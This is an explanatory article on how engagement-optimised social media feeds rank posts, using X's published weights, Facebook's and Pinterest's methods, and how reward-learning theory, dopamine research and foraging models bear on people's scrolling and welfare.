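# Engagement-optimised recommendation and human reward learning: effects on behaviour and welfare

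## What are engagement-optimised recommendation and reward learning?

Engagement-optimised recommendation is the use of software to choose what each person sees online so that they will watch, like, share, comment and come back. Most large social media and video platforms order their feeds this way. Reward learning is how people and other animals learn to repeat actions that have been rewarded and drop those that have not. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly with animals in laboratories. Feeds are a recent and very large setting for it. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026.

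Arguments about feeds tend to mix claims about mechanism (a feed acts on the brain's learning systems), behaviour (people scroll for longer because of it) and wellbeing (people are worse off for it). People often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another, and much of the subject's vocabulary exists to prevent that.

### Recommendation and engagement

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, using predictions about that person. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommenders from search, which needs a query, and from social media as a whole. A platform's effects also depend on its layout, its buttons and its other ways of finding things, so not all of Instagram's effects on people come from its recommender. Recommenders are useful because there are too many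 items to look through, and because people cannot search for news they do not know about.

Engagement is recorded behaviour on a platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, uses the word more narrowly, for actions on a single item, such as a click, a comment or time spent watching. It uses "retention" for the choice to use the platform at all, which companies measure in daily or monthly active users. In the wider sense, retention is also a kind of engagement.

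Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary course of use that people *think* correlates with value, whether to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can fail. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) give the examples of a person who engages by replying to a post out of anger and one who engages by watching addictive videos out of temptation. Engagement is still a reasonable place to start, and even *Bridging Systems* (2023), which criticises what such ranking encourages, describes it as often an effective proxy for what people want. Engagement data is also easy to collect and accumulates with every visit, whereas a survey reaches only a small fraction of users.

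Platforms that sell advertising have a further reason to measure engagement, because they earn money when people see ads, and people see more ads the longer they stay. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which $59.4 billion, nearly 98%, came from advertising. It delivered 14% more ads than a year earlier, while its daily users rose only 3%. The average user therefore saw roughly a tenth more ads, through longer use, denser placement or both. The company lists its ability to retain or increase "users and engagement levels" among the risks to its business. However, the link between a better feed and more revenue is looser than these figures may suggest. Stray and colleagues point out that ad-funded services often select posts and ads with separate recommenders, which have different objectives, and that subscription services also need people to stay.

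A feed is engagement-optimised when its makers train or tune it to raise engagement, but what this involves depends largely on the time span. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "maximising" a metric. A company may set a headline goal, such as more daily users. A team may work for six to twelve months towards a gain over a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old design. Engineers may decide whether to launch a feature based on one or two weeks of test data. The ranking formula may itself contain a term such as the probability that a person clicks on an item. A change that succeeds in one of these senses can fail in another. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the holdout group's.

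### How rewards teach

In learning theory, a reward is an outcome that makes the behaviour before it more likely to be repeated. The outcome need not be pleasant or beneficial. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) note in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that a reward's value varies with an animal's internal state and past experience.

Surprise drives reward learning. The classic demonstration is blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows. Afterwards the rat responds to the light but has learned nothing about the sound. Repeatedly pairing the sound with food was not enough to produce learning, because the light already fully predicted the food. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces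 how this result contributed to the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, in which the size of the surprise determines the amount of learning.

The simplest form of the rule needs three numbers. V is the reward a person expects, r is the reward that arrives, and a, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error, and the expectation changes as follows:

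new V = V + a(r − V)

Suppose someone posts a photo expecting 2 likes and gets 6, with a learning rate of 0.25. The error is 6 − 2 = 4, and a quarter of that is 1, so V rises from 2 to 3. If the next photo also gets 6 likes, the error is 3 and V rises to 3.75. Each further photo with 6 likes closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so once V is close to 6, another 6 likes barely change it. A photo that gets 4 likes then produces a negative error, even though 4 is twice what the person expected at the start.

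V is in effect a running average that gives recent rewards more weight. With a learning rate of 0.25, the latest reward has a weight of 25%, the one before it about 19%, and the one before that about 14%.

This version of the rule treats each post as a separate trial, whereas in life a reward usually comes at the end of a sequence: the phone buzzes, the person opens the app, the likes are there. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, extends the rule to sequences. V now stands for all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor γ, and the error at each moment is

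error = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment)

The middle term is the important addition. When a sign of coming reward raises V, this term produces a positive error before any reward has arrived.

### What dopamine neurons signal

Schultz and colleagues compared this error with recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. The table compares the equation with the recordings, using an arbitrary value of 6 for the juice and no discounting (γ = 1).

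| Event | r | V next | V now | Error | Firing of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives unannounced, before training | 6 | 0 | 0 | +6 | Burst after the juice |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 6 | 0 | +6 | Burst at the light |
| Juice arrives as predicted | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | No change |
| Predicted juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | Dip at the moment the juice was due |

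Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, across tasks, species and recording methods. There is also causal evidence from rats, in which artificially stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to restore learning about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it. Researchers dispute how much the theory covers. Some dopamine neurons don't show this pattern, dopamine release can climb steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, and dopamine also supports learning without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either improve the theory significantly or abandon it.

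Dopamine is not pleasure, despite popular talk of a "dopamine hit". As the table shows, dopamine neurons do not react to juice that arrives on schedule, though a monkey presumably still enjoys it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews more direct evidence. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related brain regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed normal facial reactions of enjoyment, such as licking their lips. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

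Robinson and Berridge distinguish "wanting", the motivation to obtain a reward, which the rats had lost, from "liking", the pleasure of having it, which they had kept. In their account dopamine drives motivation in the present, whereas in the prediction-error account it drives learning that changes later behaviour. The two theories conflict in places, but neither equates dopamine with enjoyment.

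Wanting and liking usually go together, and the clearest exceptions come from addiction. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. The experiment shows that a person can repeatedly choose something without enjoying it, but it tested a drug on people who already used it, so the result can't be applied directly to feeds.

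### Choice, habit and welfare

The equations above describe model-free learning, in which a person learns an action's value by trial and error, without a model of its consequences. Goal-directed choice uses such a model. A habit is behaviour that a context has come to trigger through repetition, and it persists even when its outcome loses value.

Three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, open the same app on the bus. Ana opens it because doing so has usually been rewarding. If the feed turns dull, she expects a little less after each visit and opens it less often. Ben wants the address of a party, which a friend has posted there, and if the friend texts it to him first, he doesn't open the app. Chloe opens it because she is on the bus with her phone in her hand, and a dull week makes little difference to how often she does so. The platform logs the same event for all three, so telling them apart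 takes something like a devaluation test, in which researchers make an outcome less valuable and check whether people still work for it.

Ana and Chloe are harder to tell apart than the example suggests. Ana's expectation falls only after she experiences the dull feed, so she too will keep opening the app for a while after it has stopped being worthwhile. For that reason, many neuroscientists treat model-free learning and habit as nearly the same thing. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) keeps them separate. In its model, reward learning adjusts how often a person posts in response to likes, while habit repeats their recent pace regardless of likes.

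The update rule has no term for wellbeing or welfare. It strengthens behaviour that earns reward, whether that behaviour is good or bad for the person, so we can't yet say whether Ana, Ben or Chloe is better off. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them, and researchers usually measure it by asking about mood, life satisfaction or mental health. Welfare is what is good for the person overall. Wellbeing scores are one measure of welfare, but considered choices and willingness to pay are others, and these measures can disagree. For example, someone who follows a war closely online may be in a worse mood as a result but still want to continue after thinking it over.

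### Two learners

The recommender behind a feed learns from its user's behaviour while the user learns from what it shows, so each is part of the other's environment.

Suppose the software estimates a 0.5 chance that Ana will finish a cooking video, and she finishes it. If the software corrects a tenth of its error, the estimate rises to 0.55, and cooking videos move up her feed. If the video was also better than Ana expected, the error in her own prediction of reward raises her V for opening the app, so she returns sooner and the software has more behaviour to learn from. Real recommenders adjust a great many parameters at once, but they also learn by reducing errors in their predictions of what users do.

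Simulations of such loops focus on how the software learns. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a recommender suggests its highest-scoring items, people sometimes choose for themselves from the items they know of, and the system retrains on the resulting choices. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) runs a loop of this kind on Amazon shopping data. Individual shoppers came to buy a wider range of things, while demand across all shoppers concentrated on a few popular items. Shopping differs from scrolling, but the example shows that a loop can have collective effects that are invisible in any one person's history. Psychologists focus instead on how the user learns. Turner and colleagues treat posting as the action and likes as the reward, and borrow their equations from work on rats that press levers for food.

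Social media is often compared to a Skinner box, the cage where a laboratory animal presses a lever for food. In *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?*, a researcher who tested the idea on Instagram data defends the comparison on the ground that users, like the animals, decide how often to act. The comparison describes users better than it describes the platform. In the classic experiment, the experimenter sets the rule for delivering food, and the rat's presses do not change it. On a platform, likes come from other people, the ranking affects how many of them see a post, and the company keeps retraining that ranking on users' behaviour.

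## How does a feed turn predicted engagement into a ranking?

Each time someone opens an app, its feed picks a few dozen items out of millions. Large platforms do this in stages. A quick method cuts the millions to a few thousand, a slower one predicts how the person would react to each of those, and a formula combines the predictions into one score per item. The best-documented large example is X, formerly Twitter, which published the working settings of its "For You" feed in August 2026 and has updated them since.

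### From millions of posts to 35

The first stage, retrieval, gathers candidate posts. X (2026) describes two main sources. One supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows, and the other searches everyone else's posts. For that search, the software turns the person's features and recent behaviour into a list of numbers, turns each post into a list of the same length, and picks the posts whose lists best match the person's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted words.

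A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the person's history of likes, replies and other actions to estimate how likely they are to take each action on each candidate post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions per post. These include the chances that the person will reply, follow the author, copy the link or report the post, as well as quantities such as how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The network scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can store the scores and reuse them for three minutes, and refreshing the feed within that time can bring back much the same posts.

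X combines the predictions into a score using a weighted sum, then adjusts the score. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. Posts from accounts the person does not follow keep 75%. X may also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place, which gives it a chance to find an audience. A final re-ranking step spreads similar posts apart. X selects 50 posts but displays only 35, because it runs its last checks for spam, violence and so on after ranking and needs spares to replace any posts it removes. X inserts ads at the end and may reorder posts so that the ads appear next to suitable ones.

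X logs what people do with the posts on their screens and trains later versions of the model on these logs. A post that someone saw and liked is a positive example for the like prediction, and one they scrolled past is a negative example. Posts that nobody saw provide no examples. If training goes well, about one in twenty posts with a predicted like probability of 5% will get a like. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report or block affects the ranking only if the post reached the person reporting or blocking through the home feed. Sharing a link in a group chat so that everyone can report the post should therefore have little effect on its ranking.

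### The weighted sum

The central formula is short:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Suppose a feed has two videos to rank and three predictions for each. The third prediction is the probability that the person, if asked, would say the video was worth their time.

| | Finish | Share | "Worth my time" |
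|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Video B | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

If the weights are 1 for finishing, 5 for sharing and 0 for the survey answer, A scores 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 and B scores 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.50, so A ranks first. If the company raises the survey weight to 0.5, A gains 0.15 and B gains 0.35. B then ranks first, with 0.85 to A's 0.80.

The order flips once the survey weight passes 0.375, even though the predictions stay the same. B would also have ranked first without any survey if the weight on sharing had been above 20, because people are twice as likely to share it. So it isn't very informative to say that a feed maximises engagement without saying which actions count and by how much. The weights affect the order only through their ratios, since doubling all of them would double every score and leave the order unchanged.

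### The weights at X and Facebook

The table gives some of X's weights. The August figures come from Antipov, and the December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with help from the AI model Claude.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
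| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

X's score multiplies each weight by the probability that one particular viewer will take that action, then adds the results. The number of likes or reports a post already has does not enter this sum. When the August figures came out, people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like, so on average predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add. Some weights are large mainly because the action is uncommon and would otherwise hardly affect the score.

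Changes in a weight are also easy to misread, because its effect depends on the other weights. Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times. But it also raised the weight of a like, by a larger proportion, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. The penalty rose relative to the weight of a copied link, which stayed at 20.

The weight on replies has caused X more trouble. In August its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry. People reply when they are angry, so the ranking showed them more of these posts. In the same post, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), Bier said that X fixed the problem by giving the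 predictor "a 15x boost" on friends' posts. The boost in the code seems to be smaller. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original, which makes a reply worth four times as much as usual.

By December, X was also labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the label for reply-seeking posts, predicted replies do not count towards those posts' ranking. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force, but the final switch for it is missing from the public code.

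In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that a like earned a post 1 point under this scheme, an emoji reaction or plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook's own researchers warned in the documents that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it did well under the new weights. Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

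X may be moving towards using attention as a ranking signal. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports Musk as saying that the company is developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post. The December code already predicts whether someone will finish a longer video, but the weight on that prediction is still zero.

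### Survey answers as a signal

Time spent is an ambiguous signal, because a person may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or to check whether it is true (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 note that people engaged more with a post the closer it came to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted in Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *Better Feeds*).

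One response is to survey users. Moehring and colleagues, a working group of researchers and former industry staff, consider a completed survey a stronger and less ambiguous signal of what someone wants than a click or a like. Few people answer surveys, and nobody can rate a video before seeing it, so platforms train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict everyone else's. YouTube described such a system in 2021. It asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only four and five stars as time well spent, and trained a model to predict other viewers' ratings. Facebook said in 2019 that it was using surveys about which posts were worth people's time. X reserves the twelfth place in its feed for an occasional survey, but it is unclear whether the answers affect ranking.

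Platforms also let people say directly what they want to see. In October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that let people describe their interests in their own words, and TikTok has controls for topics and keywords. With these controls, a platform doesn't have to predict what someone would say they want, but it still has to decide how much weight to give their request. Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what happens when someone requests fewer videos on a subject and then watches the next one to the end.

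A predictor trained on survey answers is still only an indirect measure of a feed's value to the user. Each answer is a brief judgement of one item, usually given soon after seeing it, and a person can find every video worthwhile and still regret spending the evening watching them. The ranking formula then uses a prediction of that answer, based largely on past behaviour. The predictor is trained on the minority of users who respond to surveys, who may differ from everyone else.

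Ranking also tends to make the errors in such guesses worse. If a hundred videos each have a 0.5 chance of a "worth my time" answer, and the predictor can be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, the videos at the top will be the ones it overrates, with predictions near 0.7. Viewers will be no more likely to call them worth their time than the rest. In the earlier example, video B ranked first because of its predicted 0.7. If the true figure is below 0.6, A should have stayed ahead. Creators can add to the problem once they learn what raises the prediction.

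Surveys can still be useful. A model that predicts people's survey answers can improve a feed even if it is often wrong, provided that its errors differ from those of the model that predicts clicks.

### Ranking for return visits

A company can also train its feed to bring people back. This is hard to do directly, because people return hours or days later and the platform can't tell which recommendations brought them back. Pinterest, where people browse and save images and other items called Pins, instead looks for behaviour during a visit that predicts future visits, and trains its ranking models on that behaviour (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*).

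The researchers took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and looked for behaviour on a given day that tended to precede a jump to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people made the jump. The behaviours that tended to precede it included saving Pins, following a trail from one Pin to related ones, and exploring several subjects in depth. Skimming many subjects was also positively associated with the jump, but the association turned negative once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen. Their model had modest accuracy. Given one person who made the jump and one who didn't, it would identify the one who did 65 to 70% of the time.

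The paper links these results in a chain in which deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster returns, and faster returns to retention. For example, people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner, at the median, than people with shorter ones. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational, which is a serious limitation because someone planning a wedding, for instance, will probably save more Pins, stay longer and return sooner whatever Pinterest recommends.

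The next step is to turn the chosen behaviour into labels that a model can learn to predict. For each Pin in the training data, the software collects what the same person did afterwards and adds up the valuable actions, such as saves, downloads and screenshots. Later actions count for less:

label = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the first action after the recommendation, r₂ that of the second, and so on, while γ is a discount factor like the one in temporal-difference learning. Suppose γ is 0.8 and every save or download is worth 1. Someone opens a Pin of a bookshelf, saves a different Pin at the second step and downloads another at the fourth. The bookshelf Pin's label is 0.8 + 0.8³ ≈ 1.31, even though the person never saved it. Because the label counts the actions that follow a recommendation, it could in principle reward changing what people want as well as serving what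 they already want.

Pinterest also penalises "shallow closeups". A closeup is the enlarged view that appears when someone taps a Pin, and it is shallow if they leave almost at once and take no valuable action afterwards. The company first set the time limit at one second for everyone. Overall home feed results improved, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention worsened among less regular users. The change also drew activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The company then kept the one-second limit for regular users, lowered it to half a second for the rest, and found positive trends in both groups.

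A third reward favours Pins that a person engages with even though the Pins are unlike any of that person's established interests. Pinterest gives these examples double weight in training.

Pinterest combines its predictions of deeper sessions and shallow closeups in a weighted sum of the same form as X's, with a negative weight for the closeups. It chooses the weights through an automated search for settings that raise measures of retention while leaving immediate engagement roughly unchanged.

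| Change to the home feed | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for shallow closeups | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Reward for new interests | +0.1% | +0.15% |

These figures come from A/B tests, in which the company randomly assigns people to the old ranking or the new one. The home feed tests covered 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The effects are small but statistically significant. A version that rewarded later saves also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. With the penalty, people hid and reported fewer Pins, which is some evidence that they disliked less of what they saw.

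The tests are therefore good evidence that the new labels changed behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether people had a better time. A session counts as "successful" after only one action, such as a search or a closeup, and the researchers report no measure of satisfaction or wellbeing. A month is also fairly short for a test of long-term engagement.

### What outsiders cannot see

X presented its August release as a way for people to find out "why they see particular content", as quoted by Social Media Today, but the code isn't enough to show them this. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists what X held back, including the trained parameters of the live prediction model, the instructions for the AI that classifies posts and several of the cut-offs. An outsider can learn that a predicted reply has a weight of 5 but can't work out how likely any real person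 is to reply. Researchers had already objected to the January version, which contained no weights. Still, Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that X is the only major social network to have published any of its recommendation code.

Even a complete copy of the ranking system would leave out how people respond to it. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023, readers found that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the effect on views could be smaller than double or larger than fourfold, because a higher score changes who sees a post and their reactions change its later scores. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had run an A/B test.

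Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish their input data, their weights, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build the feed. The metrics matter because people can't tell from the weights alone what the company chose them to achieve. X has published many of its weights but not the results it used to choose them, while Pinterest has described its targets and test results without giving the weights.

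## How does such a feed change the rewards a person learns from?

The same learning rules can produce very different behaviour depending on how large the rewards around a person are, how soon they follow an action, how much they vary and how much effort they take. Psychologists call these features the reward environment, and a feed changes several of them at once.

Huys and Orben (2026), in *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, take the rapid growth of social media as a sign that people might find it rewarding. But rewards are defined by their effect on behaviour, so saying that people return to a feed because it is rewarding explains little. Learning theory is more useful when it predicts how changing one property of the rewards will change behaviour.

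| Property | Prediction | Features that alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | The more a person expects per minute, the sooner they act | Personalisation |
| Effort per reward | Easier rewards bring more frequent action | Infinite scroll, one-tap likes |
| Delay | Quick rewards strengthen an action more than slow ones | Autoplay |
| Cues | A signal of reward comes to prompt the action | Notifications |
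| Stopping points | Without them, carrying on takes less effort than stopping | Autoplay, infinite scroll |
| Variability | Expectations keep missing, so learning never quite settles | Mixed videos, changing like counts |
| Change over time | Rewards exceed expectations for as long as they improve | Retraining on the person's behaviour |

### Average reward and effort

Ana can open her app every few minutes or every few hours. Frequent checking is a bother, but if she waits, she goes without whatever the app would have given her. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modelled this trade-off for rats that choose whether and how quickly to press a lever.

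Let t be the delay before acting. Acting quickly takes effort, which costs C/t, where C measures how tiring haste is. Waiting costs Rt, where R is the average reward rate, the reward the animal expects per unit of time after subtracting its costs. The total is

cost = C/t + Rt

As t grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/t² + R, is zero, which gives

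best delay = √(C/R)

With C = 4 and R = 1, the best delay is 2 and the total cost is 2 + 2 = 4. If R rises to 4, the best delay falls to 1 and the total cost is 4 + 4 = 8. An animal that still waited 2 would have a total cost of 2 + 8 = 10. Making the action easier by cutting C from 4 to 1, with R still at 1, also halves the best delay to 1. A personalised feed may raise R, and infinite scroll lowers C by removing the click to the next page. With both changes, so that R is 4 and C is 1, the best delay is 0.5.

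The formula does not include the size of the next reward, so larger rewards speed an animal up only by raising the average reward rate. The higher that average, the more reward the animal misses by taking longer over anything it does. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry rats do everything faster, including grooming, which earns no food. By analogy, someone who expects a lot from their feed might rush the washing-up. Research in Estonia's *The real effect of digital media* (2026) describes a related hypothesis, that easy digital rewards change what people consider worth their mental effort. A review, *Not Feeling It*, suggests that fast, frequent rewards could dull people's response to slower ones, but adds that the link still needs empirical study.

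The formula is limited to well-trained animals, and the model ignores any loss of appetite during a session. Niv and colleagues also proposed that the background level of dopamine signals R, but the formula could still describe behaviour correctly if that were wrong. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the dopamine claim on healthy people in two effort tasks and found that dopamine affected vigour without acting through the cost of lost time.

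The model also fits the gap between visits, or between posts, better than the time someone spends on a video. The rat in the model gets no food until its wait is over. A viewer who has not yet swiped is usually enjoying the reward already and is deciding when to leave it.

### Leaving a video and leaving a feed

Biologists ask the same question about an animal picking berries from a bush. The bush yields less and less as the berries run out, but walking to another takes time. The standard answer, called the marginal value theorem, is that the best time to leave is when the bush's yield falls below the average for the whole environment, counting travel time (*Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*).

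Suppose a video gives 6 units of reward in its first ten seconds, then 4, 2 and 1 in the next three ten-second blocks, and all videos are alike. The best time to leave depends on how long it takes to find the next video.

| Time to find the next video | Best viewing time | Average reward per ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 30 seconds | 1.7 |
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.3 |
| None | 10 seconds | 6 |

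In the first row, thirty seconds of viewing earns 12 units in 70 seconds, a higher rate than 10 units in 60 or 13 in 80. When the search disappears, the viewer should leave after ten seconds, even though the videos are no worse. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (2021) applies this reasoning to media in general. A forager will skip an item whose yield never reaches the average, so as easier rewards raise that average, a person may stop reading slow articles altogether.

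People broadly follow the theorem in computer-based foraging tasks, according to *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*, which also gives browsing social media as an example of modern foraging. They don't follow it exactly, and *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* attributes the variation in when they leave to randomness in their choices.

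Videos may also differ from bushes in that a joke or a story may give most of its reward at the end, whereas the theorem assumes that a source yields less the longer one stays. Tubefilter's *Research shows that the cure for boredom is to watch* (2024) reports experiments at the University of Toronto Scarborough in which switching between videos, or skipping around within them, made people more bored and less satisfied, even when they chose their own videos on YouTube. This suggests that swiping early can make videos less enjoyable. It does not show that the theorem mispredicts when people swipe, because boredom is not the same as an absence of reward in the learning sense.

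The same rule applies to leaving the feed, but the comparison is with everything outside it. Suppose the rest of the evening offers 3 units a minute. A magazine that starts at 8 and loses 1 each minute is worth leaving after five minutes. A feed that refills itself and keeps delivering 5 is never worth leaving under this rule. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) covers cases like this, in which the best strategy is to find a high-yield source quickly and remain there. Staying is the right choice on these numbers, but it is a mistake if the person underestimates the alternatives or if the units leave out something that matters, such as being tired the next day.

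People do stop watching, often because the bus arrives, a friend calls or something else becomes more attractive. The feed may also get worse further down the ranking, or the viewer may lose interest while there are still good videos left. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) builds a model on this last idea, using a discounted running total of the time someone has spent watching. More watching benefits them until the total reaches a threshold, above which they are fatigued and more watching may leave them worse off. The threshold is an assumption, but it shows how people could still stop watching an endless feed.

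The end of a television episode is a stopping point, because the viewer has to do something to continue. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* argues that autoplay, infinite scroll and one-swipe switching remove such moments of choice, and that the effects depend on the person's mood and self-control. Without a stopping point, the effort shifts from continuing to stopping, even though the next video is no better. Autoplay also does not fit the lever-pressing comparison well, because the next video starts by itself and the only action the reward could strengthen is staying put.

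### Delay, notifications and like counts

In temporal-difference learning, later rewards count for less. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each second of delay, a video worth 6 is worth 5.4 at the moment of the swipe when it starts one second later, but only 2.1 when it starts ten seconds later. Loading the next video in advance shortens the delay, so swiping gets more credit for the reward. Likes arrive much more slowly, over hours or days.

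Learning theory predicts that notifications become less effective when overused. Suppose half of an app's notifications lead to something worth 6 and the rest to nothing. Ignoring delay, a person learns to expect 3 on hearing the buzz, so an unexpected buzz produces a prediction error of +3. Opening the app then produces another +3 or a −3. If the company sends so many trivial notifications that only one in six is worth opening, the expectation falls to 1 and the buzz loses most of its pull.

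Alerts may also work through relief. *The Emotional Reinforcement Mechanism of and Phased Intervention Strategies* describes alerts such as "friends are viewing", which make people anxious about missing out, so they check the app to feel better. This is negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Someone could learn to check the app this way without ever enjoying what they find there.

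Like counts make social approval measurable. A person who tells a story at dinner has to judge from people's faces how well it went. If they post it online, they can see that it got 4 likes when their last post got 6, and can compare both with a friend's 40. They can therefore notice a small disappointment that they might have missed at dinner.

### Is a feed like a slot machine?

The slot-machine comparison is about reinforcement schedules, the rules that link responses to rewards. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on how many responses an animal makes. A rat might get food on every fifth press (a fixed ratio) or have a one-in-five chance on each press (a random ratio, as in slot machines). On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next response collects it. Checking a letterbox is similar, since looking ten times a day does not bring more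 post. Animals respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules with the same rate of reward, because extra responses earn more only on ratio schedules. The delay formula is exact for ratio schedules. On interval schedules, the best delay still shrinks as R rises, but the mathematics is more complicated.

A feed resembles a ratio schedule in some ways and an interval schedule in others. Swiping is like a ratio schedule because more swipes bring more videos, but the chance of a good one changes with the ranking and the person's history. Refreshing is closer to an interval schedule, at least on X, where a second refresh within three minutes may bring little new. Checking for likes also resembles an interval schedule, except that likes accumulate while the person is away.

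Slot machines also differ from feeds in that each play costs money and usually wins nothing, while a swipe takes only a moment and usually brings something at least mildly interesting. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* finds no direct evidence that recommenders implement a variable-ratio schedule, in which the number of responses needed for a reward varies unpredictably. Showing that a company had calibrated one would require design records that are not public. The review does accept that social feedback online is variable and intermittent, and that such feedback can keep people motivated.

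People can keep scrolling even when the rewards are predictable, although the comparison also tends to assume that they scroll because the rewards are unpredictable. A fully predicted reward produces no prediction error, which ends learning but not the behaviour. Someone who correctly expects every video to be worth 6 still has good reason to keep watching.

The basic learning rule also does not make an unpredictable reward more attractive than a steady one. If a machine pays 1 unit a fifth of the time, the expectation hovers around 0.2, so a win gives an error of +0.8 and a miss gives −0.2. Misses are four times as common as wins, so the errors cancel out on average. Under this rule, a person would value the machine no more than one that paid 0.2 every time.

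Something else must therefore explain the appeal of uncertainty, and it might be that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. If they learned twice as fast from the good ones, their expectation would settle around 0.33, well above the true average. However, Turner and colleagues found little evidence of this bias in posting on Twitter.

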